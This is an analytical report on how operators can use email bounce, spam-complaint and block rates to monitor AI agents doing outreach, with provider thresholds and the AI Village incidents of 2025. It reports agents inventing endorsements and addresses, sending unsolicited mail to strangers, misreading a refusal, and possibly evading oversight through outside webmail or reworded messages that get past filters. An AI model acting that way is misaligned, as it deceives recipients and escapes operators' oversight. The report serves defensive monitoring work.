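AI Village does not report how many emails bounced, but if most of the addresses did not exist, the bounce rate was probably above 50%, five times the level at which Amazon SES may suspend an account. Anyone monitoring the rate would have known within the first few dozen emails that something was wrong with the addresses. For a slow campaign, a percentage works better than a daily count. Even if all 300 messages had bounced, spreading them evenly over two weeks would have produced about 21 failures a day, below Clayton's threshold of 40.

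Nobody could have learned of the false endorsement from the bounces. Two other models in the experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent seven emails each. GPT-5's contained made-up endorsements, while Gemini's were truthful. Bounce rates would not show this difference because they depend on whether the addresses work. AI Village has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

### Limits that sending services enforce

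Sending services limit bounces partly to protect the IP addresses that their customers share. AWS's *Why is my Amazon SES sending account under review or paused?* gives this as a reason for suspending accounts. Amazon SES recommends a bounce rate under 2%, puts an account under review at 5%, and may pause its sending at 10%.

Companies that provide email specifically for AI agents have adopted similar numbers. Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits* sets thresholds of 5% for a review and 10% for a pause, based only on hard bounces to addresses that do not exist. AgentMail advises staying under 2%, warns against scraped lists because many of their addresses are invalid, and may suspend sending when bounces and complaints indicate a problem.

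Rally's *Email Health Thresholds*, last updated in November 2025, gives a bounce rate limit of 9.5% for each connected domain over the past 30 days, and Rally checks the rate every three hours. Microsoft requires customers who want to send in large volumes through its Azure email service to have a failure rate under 1%. Mailgun also has thresholds but does not state them on its advice page.

| Service | Advised or required rate | What happens above the limit |
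|---|---|---|
| Amazon SES, according to AWS | Under 5%, ideally under 2% | Review at 5%; possible pause at 10% |
| Nylas | Under 2% | Review at 5%; pause at 10% |
| AgentMail | Under 2% | Possible suspension, with no fixed figure given |
| Rally | No more than 9.5% over 30 days | Pause |
| Azure email, according to Microsoft | Under 1% for higher sending quotas | Demand for a fix; in extreme cases, reduced or suspended service |
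| Mailgun | Not stated | Temporary shutdown of the domain |

These rates are not directly comparable. Microsoft's 1% refers to a "failure rate", which may include more than bounces from nonexistent addresses. With a fixed window such as Rally's, a bad campaign stops counting after a month, while the representative volume at Amazon SES can cover a longer period for someone who sends little. In very small campaigns, one bad address has a large effect, since an agent that has sent 20 emails reaches 5% with a single bounce.

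Enforcement can be automatic. In January 2026, a customer asked why Microsoft's service had blocked their subscription, and Microsoft (2026) replied that the system had reacted to a high rate of failed emails. The remedies included sending from the customer's own domain and keeping delivery logs, which the customer would have needed to notice the problem before the block.

Whether the operator gets a warning depends on the service. When AWS starts a review, it emails the address registered for the AWS account, which may differ from the one the agent sends from. Its dashboard shows the same information that the SES team uses to judge accounts, according to AWS's *Using reputation metrics to track bounce and complaint rates* (2026). Customers can also set an alarm that stops all sending at a bounce rate they choose, such as 3%, well before AWS would act.

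A customer's software cannot detect a review at Nylas. Messages continue to go out, and an agent would first notice a change when Nylas pauses sending and the agent gets an error. Only Nylas staff can lift the pause. Nylas does offer an automatic notice of each bounce as it happens, and advises customers to stop sending if their bounce rate climbs. It would be unwise to leave that decision to the agent, because its task gives it a reason to keep sending.

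None of this covers an agent that sends from a person's own Gmail or Outlook account. Nylas notes that its thresholds do not apply to these connected accounts, which are subject to the mailbox provider's rules instead.

### Unwanted mail that does not bounce

A low rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because there are several ways to get it without anyone's consent.

A sender can avoid bounces by checking the addresses first. A checking service can open a session with foo.com, name the recipient, note the reply and disconnect before sending any text. Mailgun sells such a check, and both Nylas and AgentMail recommend validating addresses before sending. This is sensible for honest senders, whose lists also contain typing errors and old entries. But if Smith's agent runs the 5,000 bought addresses through a checker and drops the 1,150 that fail, the remaining 3,850 appeals will cause hardly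 any bounces, even though the recipients never asked for them. An operator who can see the checker's results should treat the share of rejected addresses as the bounce rate the campaign would otherwise have had.

A more devious way to check a list is to send to it through other companies' mail systems, which Twilio calls waterfalling. The owner of an illicit list sends to it through one service after another, each time removing the addresses that bounced and the people who complained. The owner then moves the remaining addresses to a reputable service, where the bounce and complaint rates now look good. Twilio's April 2026 policy forbids this. It also forbids sending mail without prior consent to addresses taken from the internet or social media, or to general addresses such as info@. An agent that collects contact addresses from websites and emails them without consent breaks these rules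 even if no message bounces.

Catch-all domains hide bad addresses from both senders and address checkers. The mail server of such a domain accepts mail for any name before the @ sign, whether or not the mailbox exists. If foo.com worked this way, an agent could try jones@, j.jones@ and jjones@ and receive the same `250 OK` each time. The messages might go to a shared mailbox, disappear, or bounce later. Clayton observed that some large sites accepted everything so that spammers could not learn which addresses were real, and found that a spam run sent only to such sites would produce no errors. Such sites were exceptions in 2004. In ZeroBounce's figures for 2025, catch-all addresses make up more than 1 billion of the 11 billion checked, but this sample includes only addresses its customers submitted.

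The operator can partly correct for catch-all domains by excluding them from the bounce rate. These domains accept mail to any address, so their acceptance is no evidence that an address is real. If an agent sends 500 messages, 100 of them to catch-all domains, and 40 of the other 400 bounce, the corrected rate is 10% instead of 8%.

Finally, an agent can look addresses up. Most charities publish one, and an agent that copies it correctly from the contact page will have few bounces. If the AI Village agents had done this, their campaign's bounce rate would have looked healthy, but the campaign would have done more harm, because emails with invented endorsements and user numbers could have reached hundreds of organisations instead of a few dozen people.

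## Spam-complaint rates

A spam complaint is a recipient's report that a message is spam, usually made with a button in the mail program. Recipients can complain about unwanted mail even when none of it bounces. The complaint rate is the number of complaints divided by the number of messages delivered, or by the number delivered to the inbox, depending on the provider.

According to Spam Resource's *What is the Yahoo Complaint Feedback Loop (FBL or CFL)* (2022), mail to people who did not sign up draws more complaints than mail to people who did, and providers use complaint rates when deciding which senders to block. Google and Yahoo both set their upper limit at three complaints per thousand messages, so a sender can break their rules even if 997 of every 1,000 recipients report nothing. The share of recipients who disliked the mail may be many times the complaint rate.

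### From the spam button to the sender

Suppose Jones reads the agent's pitch in a Yahoo mailbox and reports it as spam. Yahoo can count that report against bar.com's reputation straight away. Smith learns of it only through a feedback loop, which at Yahoo works like this:

1. Yahoo reads the message's DKIM signature to see which domain signed it.
2. If the domain's owner has enrolled it in Yahoo's Complaint Feedback Loop, Yahoo emails a report to the address the owner registered.
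3. The owner, or a sending service acting for the owner, finds the original message and takes Jones off the list.

The report follows the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF), a standard defined in *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports* (Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy, 2010). It is an email with three parts. The first is a short explanation for human readers. The second is a block for software, which must give the type of report (such as "abuse"), the program that created it and the version of the format. This block may also give the arrival date, the sending machine's IP address and the recipient's address. The third is the original message, or at least its headers. Each report normally concerns a single message, so a sender can count complaints by counting reports. Shafranovich and colleagues warn against assuming that the software block is accurate, and treat the original message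 as the main evidence.

The attached message may be more useful than the complaint itself to anyone checking an agent, because it is a copy of what the agent wrote from a source other than the agent. If one of the AI Village emails with the invented Heifer endorsement had produced such a report, the operators could have read the false claim in it, even if the recipient had complained only because the email was unsolicited.

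Yahoo's *FAQs* confirm that its reports contain the full headers and the original text. The reports cover AOL and the thousands of other domains that Yahoo hosts. Sending services generally enrol their customers' domains, but a domain's owner can also enrol it directly and have the reports sent to any address the owner controls. Smith should choose an address whose inbox the agent cannot open.

Microsoft's equivalent, the Junk Email Reporting Program, covers complaints from Outlook.com users and is organised by IP address instead of domain. Microsoft's *Outlook.com Smart Network Data Services* states that a sender must request access to the IP addresses it is responsible for, so a customer who sends through a service's shared IP addresses would normally depend on the service to pass complaints on. Reports typically start within about 72 hours of enrolment, according to Microsoft's *Services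 for Senders and ISPs*, so an operator who enrols on the day an agent starts sending emails could miss the complaints from the whole campaign.

Microsoft's reports have also become less informative. Microsoft announced on its older portal that it would send only the headers of the offending message, without the text. The new format began to replace the old one on 11 June 2026. It no longer names the recipient (Moulene, 2026, *Outlook Feedback Loop Is Transitioning to ARF*), so senders have to identify the message by its ID or by a label they added themselves. Smith can do this with an independent copy of everything the agent sent, but without one would have to ask the agent what it wrote and to whom.

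### Why Gmail gives only totals

Gmail does not send a report for each complaint. AWS's *Understanding Google Postmaster Tools (spam complaints) for Amazon SES email senders* says this protects privacy, because spammers and data brokers could use such reports to track people. A spammer who received a report of Jones's complaint could also learn that someone reads mail at Jones's address.

Google shows senders their spam-complaint rates as percentages in Postmaster Tools. Senders can break these down by campaign if they add a Feedback-ID header, which holds an identifier for the sender and up to three others, such as one for the customer or the campaign. Google's *Feedback Loop* explains that an identifier appears only if it has an unusual spam rate, enough messages carry it and enough different users report them. An identifier must not be unique to each message, since that would reveal who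 complained.

An operator could use this header to distinguish an agent's mail from everyone else's. Amazon SES lets customers set two of the identifiers, so Smith could put one label on the agent's messages and another on those of human colleagues. Smith could then see that the agent's mail caused the complaints, provided there was enough of it. AWS advises customers who see no data to look again after sending thousands of emails, far more than the 500 in Sloan's example.

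Gmail also gives sending services totals. Twilio receives an anonymous report about customers of concern, according to its *Google Feedback Loop (Spam Complaints)*. When a complaint arrives through an ordinary feedback loop, Twilio automatically stops further mail to that person, but it can't do this for Gmail users because it doesn't know who complained. An agent that works through the same list twice may therefore write again to Gmail users who reported it.

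### How Gmail calculates its rate

Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* defines the user-reported spam rate as the percentage of messages that reach an engaged recipient's inbox and that the recipient then marks as spam. If Gmail puts a message in the spam folder and the recipient marks it as "not spam", it counts as a message delivered to the inbox. The dashboard covers only mail to Gmail accounts with a valid DKIM signature. In simplified form:

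**spam rate = spam reports on inbox messages ÷ messages delivered to engaged recipients' inboxes**

Google does not define "engaged" on that page. The term presumably excludes abandoned accounts, which would otherwise lower the rate because their owners never complain. Senders can't reproduce the figure because they don't know which recipients count as engaged or which messages reached the inbox.

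Google warns that the spam-complaint rate can seem low when Gmail has sent much of a sender's mail to spam. The rate falls when the filter mainly removes mail to the people most likely to complain. Google's explanation, that recipients then get fewer of the messages in their inboxes, is incomplete, because removing messages at random would reduce complaints and inbox messages by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged.

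Suppose Smith's domain sends 10,000 messages in a day to engaged Gmail users. Of these, 2,000 go to people who know Smith and never complain. The other 8,000 go to strangers, who report one in 200 of the messages that reach their inboxes.

| What the filter does | Inbox messages | Complaints | Complaints ÷ inbox messages | Complaints ÷ all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts everything in the inbox | 10,000 | 40 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
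| Junks half of the mail at random | 5,000 | 20 | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| Junks 7,000 of the messages to strangers | 3,000 | 5 | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| Junks 7,800 of the messages to strangers | 2,200 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Smith sent the same messages to the same people in every row. In the last row, Gmail classified nearly all of the outreach as spam, yet the spam rate is half of Google's recommended maximum of 0.1%. If 100 strangers then moved their copies from the spam folder to the inbox, the number of inbox messages would rise to 2,300 and the rate would fall slightly further.

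The rate can even drop to zero or disappear. Google lists both as common problems and attributes them to a history of complaints, which leads Gmail to send the mail to spam. Nobody then reports the few messages that still reach an inbox. An operator whose high rate suddenly disappears should check where the mail is going before concluding that the agent has improved. A low spam rate combined with a poor domain reputation also suggests that the mail is going to spam.

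Google's Postmaster Tools now partly corrects for this. According to a September post on the trade blog Spam Resource (Iverson, 2026), it can show senders a plain-language verdict that users don't want their messages. Google bases this verdict on spam reports from the inbox, on users not moving messages out of the spam folder, or on both, so it can also apply to a sender whose mail mostly goes to spam.

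### The limits in force

Google asks senders to keep their spam-complaint rate, which it calculates daily, below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For bulk senders, broadly those sending about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, inbox placement suffers above 0.1% and gets worse from 0.3%. Bulk senders whose rate exceeds 0.3% also lose access to mitigation, Google's help with delivery problems, until their rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

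For a high spam rate, Google's table of consequences lists only the loss of delivery support and mitigation, while the consequences for missing authentication and faulty DNS records include temporary or permanent refusals and placement in spam. The trade press often describes the spam-rate limit more dramatically. emailexpert's *Gmail's 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target* calls 0.3% the point where Gmail starts rejecting or junking mail. Senders above 0.3% may well find much of their mail in junk, but Google describes this as an effect that grows with complaints, with no cutoff at 0.3%.

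Postmaster Tools now warns senders once their rate exceeds 0.1%, as emailexpert reports. Google's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, lists this warning among the possible results, so an operator's software can check for it and stop an agent automatically. The same list includes a result for senders with too little mail to judge, so the software can't assume that a sender without a warning is below the threshold.

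Yahoo also requires a rate below 0.3%. Its *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* states that Yahoo calculates the rate by dividing complaints by mail delivered to the inbox. Spam Resource (2025) reports that since October 2025, senders have been able to see this rate in Yahoo's Insights dashboard, which marks a warning line at 0.1% and an enforcement line at 0.3%. Yahoo shows a day's rate only when mail volume exceeds an undisclosed minimum. It evaluates mail continuously and may defer messages from domains with many complaints.

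Amazon SES acts on the customer's account rather than on single messages. It puts an account under review at a complaint rate of 0.1% and may pause the account's sending at 0.5%.

| Company | Complaints divided by | First threshold | Second threshold | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Messages in engaged recipients' inboxes | 0.1% | 0.3% | Increasing harm to inbox placement; no mitigation for bulk senders above 0.3% |
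| Yahoo | Messages delivered to the inbox | 0.1% (warning) | 0.3% | Mail may be deferred, sent to spam or rejected |
| Amazon SES | Messages the customer sends | 0.1% | 0.5% | Review at 0.1%; possible pause at 0.5% |

According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, the company shows IP address owners their complaint rates, but the rules it introduced for high-volume senders in May 2025 are about authentication.

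A sender can be well within one company's limit and far over another's. Gmail doesn't pass individual complaints to Amazon SES, so Smith's complaint rate at SES reflects only people who use other providers. It could be zero on a day when Gmail users report four in every thousand messages as spam. If the agent's list contains few Gmail users, the SES rate can be high while Gmail's is low.

### The gap for business outreach

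Google's sender rules, including the 0.3% limit on spam complaints, apply only to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, not to Google Workspace accounts, which organisations use with their own domain names. Postmaster Tools likewise shows data only on mail to personal accounts. If foo.com uses Workspace and Jones, Brown and Green all report the agent's pitch as spam, their complaints don't count towards the rate that Google shows Smith.

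The exemption depends on who receives the mail. If Smith's agent sends from a Workspace account to a personal Gmail address, the rules apply.

Microsoft's feedback loop may have a similar gap. In *Does the Junk Mail Reporting Program (JMRP) send complaint reports* (ChrisL-7862, 2026), a February 2026 thread on Microsoft's support forum, a sender reported receiving complaints from hotmail.com and outlook.com users but not a test complaint from a business domain with Outlook email. The forum's moderator could not say whether this was intended. A single test proves little, but senders can't count on receiving complaints from business users of Outlook.

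This is a serious limitation for judging agents, because an agent looking for customers will often write to companies. Suppose that of the 430 messages that got through in the earlier campaign, 300 went to company domains and 130 to gmail.com addresses. Gmail's spam rate could reflect at most the 130, and Google would probably show no figure for so few. Recipients at the company addresses could complain to their IT departments or reply to Smith, but their objections would not count toward any public limit that could trigger a warning.

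### The AI Village emails of December 2025

The Christmas message to Rob Pike was part of a larger campaign. According to the experiment's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), ten agents were instructed on 22 December to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

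Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 thank-you emails to software developers on the first day, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. They checked each one by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder. These checks were good evidence that an email had been sent, but not that anyone appreciated it. The agents had counted 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day, most of them emails. AI Digest mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business. A language model wrote this part of the account, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

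Recipients then objected. Dan Abramov, a software developer, replied that "spamming people" was not a kindness and asked the agent to tell the others. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, wrote back "Stop." Pike objected publicly on the social network Bluesky.

Two objections by reply in 157 acts is a rate of about 1.3%, more than four times Google's upper limit of 0.3%. The number of emails is uncertain because some acts were not emails and AI Digest elsewhere mentions hundreds of emails. But the agents would have had to send more than 660 emails for two objections to fall below the limit. It is reasonable to conclude that the campaign was unwelcome, although one more or one fewer objection would change the rate considerably.

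No mailbox provider would have calculated that 1.3%. Abramov and van Rossum sent replies, which don't count as spam reports. The volume was also too low, at around 40 acts a day spread over many providers. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) found in the experiment's logs that Opus 4.5 had emailed three people, at microsoft.com, python.org and golang.org, in half an hour on Christmas morning. None of these is a personal Gmail address, so spam reports from all three would not have counted towards Gmail's rate.

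Bounces would probably have revealed little as well, because Opus 4.5 found real addresses, whereas the agents had made up most of the addresses in the charity campaign a few weeks earlier. Opus 4.5 took the web address of a change that a developer had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and added ".patch", which reveals the author's email address.

The clearest signals were therefore written replies, which went to a mailbox that an agent managed. Opus 4.5 found Abramov's message there, and the other agents learned of the complaints. An operator who relied on agents to report such replies would have no protection if an agent misread one, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misread Heifer's refusal.

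Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, responded by changing the agents' instructions to stop them from sending unsolicited email. On 26 December Binksmith also barred them from commenting on or proposing changes to other people's projects on GitHub. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little of people's time, but acknowledged that the change should probably have come when the agents started writing to charities.

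Simon Willison, a programmer who investigated the incident, objects to how AI Village described the problem. The organisers' November article focused on errors and made-up claims in the emails. Willison argues that the fault lay in letting agents write to strangers without human review, and that humans should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time. The December emails support this. The message to Pike praised real achievements and named its sender as an AI, so it would probably have passed a check for false claims, but Pike was still furious.

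Willison at first thought the operators should have disabled the agents' email accounts instead of relying on instructions, but then noticed that the agents had a browser and could have registered for free webmail elsewhere. Complaints about mail from such an account would go to the webmail provider, and the operators might never hear of them.

### People who do not complain

Most people who dislike a message do not report it. They may delete it, ignore it or never see it because it went to spam. Batch, which sends marketing messages for its customers, lists deletion as one reason complaint figures are incomplete. Some mailbox providers also pass on a complaint only if the user made it in the provider's own webmail or app and agreed to share it. At the French provider Orange, only about 10% of users agree.

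Batch suggests multiplying the complaint rates from such providers by five to ten. If Smith receives two complaints from Orange users, the real number of spam reports might be around 20, assuming that users who agree to share their reports complain as often as everyone else. The correction doesn't account for people who disliked the message but didn't report it, and nobody can estimate their number from complaints alone.

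A more serious omission is fraud victims, who do not report a message they believe. The complaint rate may therefore fall as an agent gets better at lying. A clumsy false invoice sent to 1,000 accounts clerks might draw 20 reports and a convincing one only two, even though the convincing one would do more damage.

The same is true of smaller deceptions. A charity that believed the agents' false claim that another charity had adopted their benefits tool had no reason to report the email as spam, and might have sent an encouraging reply.

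Many complaints can also be about senders that are already known. *Using Early Results from the 'spamHINTS' Project* (Clayton, 2006) examined reports that a British provider, Demon Internet, had received about its own customers. From mid-2005, Demon accepted reports in bulk from other providers such as AOL. The total rose sharply, but the number of problem customers Demon identified hardly changed, because most of the new reports concerned the same cases.

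Clayton estimated from mail logs that about 80 Demon customers were sending spam or viruses at any one time. Traffic sampled at a London internet exchange over 24 hours then suggested a much larger problem. It showed 6,834 machines on Demon's network sending email, of which 3,485 received none. Only 143 of those 3,485 belonged to customers who had arranged to send mail directly to AOL, a sign that they were sending mail deliberately. Clayton concluded that more than 3,000 customers probably had a problem.

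That figure is inferred from traffic patterns, because the sample contained no message content. Most of the machines were infected home and office computers, which behave differently from an agent with a mailbox. Still, thousands of reports had done little to help Demon find new cases, and the problem had looked small because no one had reported the other customers. An operator who has received no complaints about an agent could likewise underestimate the problem.

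### Complaints about mail people asked for

Complaints can also overstate how much of a sender's mail is spam. Someone who signed up for a charity's newsletter may later report it as spam because the unsubscribe link is hard to find or requires a password they have forgotten. The charity had consent and deceived no one, but the complaint counts as much as one about a fraudulent invoice.

Google and Yahoo require one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail from bulk senders. A header in each message lets the mail program show its own unsubscribe button near the sender's name. Google does not reject mail for lacking the header, but warns that recipients are more likely to report unwanted messages without it. Google's Postmaster Tools can show senders that most of their messages reported as spam had no one-click unsubscribe, which helps an operator recognise this cause of complaints.

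Senders that are slow to process unsubscribe requests may also draw more spam complaints. Google wants senders to honour these requests within 48 hours, while US law allows 10 business days. If someone unsubscribes from a charity's emails on Monday and gets another appeal on Friday, the charity may have complied with the law, but the recipient has good reason to report the email as spam.

An agent that sends from an ordinary mailbox is likely to have this problem. The AI Village agents typed their messages into Gmail's web page, which offers no way to add an unsubscribe header. Their recipients could reply, delete the message or report it. That is normal for a single personal email, but someone who receives a series of automated follow-ups has no simple way to unsubscribe.

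An operator can test whether difficulty unsubscribing is causing complaints by making it easier and keeping the recipients and messages otherwise similar. If complaints fall, some of the earlier ones probably came from people who only wanted to leave the list, but the remaining recipients may still not want the mail. If an agent writes to 5,000 bought addresses and includes a prominent unsubscribe button, many strangers will use it instead of reporting spam. The operator should therefore count unsubscribe requests alongside complaints. If 200 people who never joined the list ask to leave it after one message, the campaign was unwelcome even if the complaint rate stays below 0.1%.

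## Blocks, delays and junk-folder placement

Mail systems also act before any recipient complains. The server at foo.com may refuse Smith's message because of the machine that sent it, defer it until a later attempt, or accept it but put it in the junk folder. Smith's own email provider may block the account from sending any mail. Smith can see only some of these outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What the sender sees |
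|---|---|---|
| Permanent refusal | The receiving server rejects the message with a 5xx reply | The code and usually a reason, either at once or in a later failure notice |
| Deferral | The receiving server gives a 4xx reply, and the sending server tries again later | The code, if someone reads the delivery log; otherwise only a delay, or a failure notice once the sending server gives up |
| Junk placement | The receiving server accepts the message, and the filter puts it in the junk folder | The same `250 OK` as for a message in the inbox |
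| Suspension | The sender's own provider stops the account from sending | An error message at the next attempt to send |

A block is a refusal based on who sent the mail, how they sent it or what it contains. A "No such user" reply is therefore a permanent refusal but not a block.

### Calculating a block rate

The sending services described above set limits on bounces and complaints, but not on blocks. An operator can calculate a block rate from the delivery log:

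**block rate = messages refused for policy reasons ÷ delivery attempts**

An attempt means one message to one recipient, including any retries. If each retry counted separately, a server that tried a deferred message ten times would record ten refusals. A deferral counts as a block only if the stated reason is policy and the message never gets through.

In the earlier 500-message campaign, receiving servers permanently refused 20 messages for policy reasons, so the block rate is 4%. Another 40 messages went to nonexistent mailboxes, for a bounce rate of 8%. Neither rate includes the ten messages sent to full mailboxes, or the 25 that greylisting delayed, since those 25 arrived.

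The denominator of a rejection rate has to include attempts that fail early. In the spam traffic that *Shining Light into the Tunnel* examined, servers ended about 76% of connections before the sender had named a recipient. The rejection rate mentioned earlier, also 76%, covers only messages sent over the remaining connections. Counting every connection raises it to about 94%.

To separate blocks from bounces, the operator can start with the middle number of the three-part code. In Google's *Gmail SMTP errors and codes*, a middle 1 concerns the address, a 2 the recipient's mailbox, and a 7 security or policy. So 5.1.1 (the account does not exist) is a bounce, and most 5.7.x codes are blocks. But the number is not always enough:

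- Gmail uses 5.7.1 for about 20 different problems. They include a message that is probably unsolicited, a domain with a very low reputation, a missing From line and a sender who has used up a daily quota.
- The code 5.2.1 can mean that the account is inactive or that its owner is receiving mail too fast.
- One reply with the temporary code 4.7.0 states that Gmail has blocked the message because of the domain's reputation. Software that goes by the number will try again.
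- The tag "gcdp" at the end of a reply means that the recipient's own organisation set the rule. That refusal reflects one company's policy, not Google's general opinion of the sender.

The operator should therefore keep the whole reply, not just a label such as "hard bounce". The text after the number often includes a link or a provider's own code that the sender can look up (Word to the Wise, *Your bounce classification is a bit rubbish*, 2024).

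### Gmail's refusal codes

Many of Gmail's codes come in pairs, with a temporary code for mail it slows down and a permanent code for mail it rejects.

| Stated reason | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The sending machine has no reverse DNS record, or the record does not match | 4.7.23 | 5.7.25 |
| Neither SPF nor DKIM passed | 4.7.26 | 5.7.26 |
| SPF did not pass | 4.7.27 | 5.7.27 |
| DKIM did not pass | 4.7.30 | 5.7.30 |
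| The connection lacked TLS, the standard encryption | 4.7.29 | 5.7.29 |
| The domain has no DMARC policy | 4.7.31 or 4.7.40 | 5.7.40 |
| The From line does not match the authenticated domain | 4.7.32 | 5.7.32 |
| Gmail noticed an unusual rate of mail | 4.7.28 | 5.7.28 |

(For a missing DMARC policy, Google gives 4.7.31 in its FAQ and 4.7.40 in its full list.)

Every row except the last concerns domain or server setup. An honest charity with a careless administrator can trigger all of the codes in those rows, while a competent fraudster can avoid them. Failed authentication accounted for only 0.31% of the rejected messages in *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, although servers may have closed other connections earlier because of missing reverse DNS.

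The 4.7.28 replies are more informative because they concern what the sender does. They also identify what Gmail was counting, such as the IP address, the domain that signed the mail, or a domain linked in the messages. Some versions mention an unusual rate of "email" and others an unusual rate of "unsolicited email", which is stronger evidence of spam. But new senders often get this code. *Gmail postmaster*, a guide from the email consultancy Postmastery, explains that one version typically means the domain has no sending history. An agent that starts using a newly registered domain could get this reply whatever it writes.

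Receiving servers sometimes reject or delay mail even when the sender has done nothing wrong. *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation* (Hager and Petrlic, 2026) describes correctly authenticated mail that is still rejected, often with temporary errors that seem arbitrary, and concludes that the authentication methods themselves do not cause these errors. Gmail has a version of its 4.7.26 error code for cases where a temporary DNS failure prevents the authentication check. The receiving provider can also be at fault. In an undated notice on its support site for senders, Microsoft acknowledges a problem that may cause it to temporarily reject mail from some IP addresses more often. If an agent's deferrals suddenly increase, the operator should first check whether other mail from the same server has the same problem.

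An agent's behavior after a refusal can be stronger evidence of abuse than the refusal itself. Microsoft forbids senders to Outlook.com from retransmitting a message to a recipient after a permanent refusal, and requires them to stop writing to that recipient after several such refusals. It also forbids checking whether addresses exist without sending them mail, a common way to remove invalid addresses from a mailing list. If Gmail rejected a pitch as unsolicited and the agent then sent five reworded versions to the same person, the agent was probably trying to get past the filter.

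### Stricter enforcement since 2025

Microsoft announced new rules for high-volume senders on 2 April 2025 and began enforcing them on 5 May. They apply to domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. According to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, both SPF and DKIM must pass, the domain must publish a DMARC record, and the domain verified by at least one of the two checks must match the one in the From line. Mail that fails gets the reply `550 5.7.515 Access denied`.

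Shortly before the start date, Microsoft changed the penalty for failing mail from junk-folder placement to rejection. The company's announcement, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025), notes the change on 29 April. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes Microsoft's reason, which was that nobody would have to wonder why mail was in the junk folder. However, Microsoft's policy page for senders still describes junk placement first and possible rejection later, so an operator who sees no 5.7.515 rejections can't conclude that the mail is reaching inboxes.

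Gmail has had similar rules for bulk senders since February 2024 and stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent refusals. A domain that sends about 5,000 messages in a day, even once, is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, so if Smith's company once sent a large newsletter from news.bar.com, the bulk rules also apply to the agent's 500 emails from bar.com. A sender that has never reached that volume still needs reverse DNS and either SPF or DKIM.

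A block rate that rose in May or November 2025 may reflect the new enforcement rather than a change in what the agent was sending.

### Limits on the sending account

Agents often send email from ordinary business mailboxes on Google Workspace or Microsoft 365. Both providers limit how much these mailboxes can send, whether or not recipients object.

| | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
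| One mailbox | 2,000 messages a day, to at most 2,000 different outside recipients | 10,000 recipients a day and 30 messages a minute |
| Whole organisation | No total on Google's page of limits | 10,000 outside recipients a day with one licence, 22,059 with 100 |
| Trial account | 500 messages a day | 500 outside recipients a day for the whole organisation |
| Above the limit | No new messages for up to 24 hours | No mail to outsiders until the total for the past 24 hours falls below the limit |

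After a trial, Google raises the limit only once the customer has paid at least $100, and the increase can take up to 75 more days. The figures for Microsoft's mailbox limits come from the University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Microsoft Exchange Online Limits*. Microsoft had also planned to limit each mailbox to 2,000 external recipients a day, but it cancelled the plan in January and left the other limits in place (Microsoft, 2026).

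The limit for a whole organisation is newer. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the formula, where *n* is the number of paid email licences:

**daily outside recipients = 500 × n^0.7 + 9,500**

Microsoft started enforcing its Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL), a daily cap on outside recipients, for small customers in April 2025 and reached the largest commercial ones in April 2026. Microsoft's *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) sets lower limits for new organisations, with the change due to be complete by the end of November 2026. A new organisation gets 10% of its quota for the first 30 days and 25% until day 60. With a single licence, that is 1,000 outside recipients a day in the first month, 2,500 in the second and 10,000 after that. The update also cuts the daily limit for trial customers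 from 5,000 to 500.

These limits are too high to catch many outreach campaigns. An agent could send 500 pitches in a day from a paid Workspace account and use only a quarter of its message allowance. From a Microsoft mailbox, it could send them in about 17 minutes. Reaching a limit shows only that an agent sent a lot of mail, not that anyone minded. A restriction for spam is more serious. Google lifts an ordinary quota block within a day, but it may permanently block an account from sending email for spamming.

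When a Microsoft customer exceeds the organisation's sending limit, the sender gets error code 5.7.233, or 5.7.232 on a trial. These errors come from the sender's own provider and the messages never leave it, so they do not belong in the block rate, even though they look like policy refusals by the recipient's server.

The limits are also useful because they require the provider to count messages. With Microsoft, an organisation's administrators can look up how many outside recipients it has written to in the past 24 hours, and a separate report lists the top senders. With Google, administrators can see how many messages each user has sent. An operator can compare these totals with the agent's log, provided the agent has no administrator login.

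### Blocklists

Receiving servers usually consult a blocklist through the DNS. If Smith's server has the IP address 192.0.2.25, foo.com's server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the list and looks up 25.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org. An answer such as 127.0.0.2 means Spamhaus has listed the address as a source of spam. If the name does not exist, the address is not on the list. The operator can make the same check without waiting for a refusal.

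In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched 190 million failure notices for the names of known blocklists to find out how many receivers use them. Customers of Coremail, a large Chinese email provider, had received the notices over 15 months. Servers for 307,244 domains named a blocklist, and about 90% of these domains used Spamhaus. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used a blocklist. The true numbers are higher because some servers do not name the list they use.

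A listing can stop nearly all of a sender's mail to some providers. While Spamhaus listed the researchers' own test server, seven of 15 popular email providers rejected more than 99% of its messages. The test servers stayed on various lists for seven to 30 days. Providers may therefore keep rejecting mail from an agent's address for weeks after the agent has stopped its outreach, even if someone else is using the address by then.

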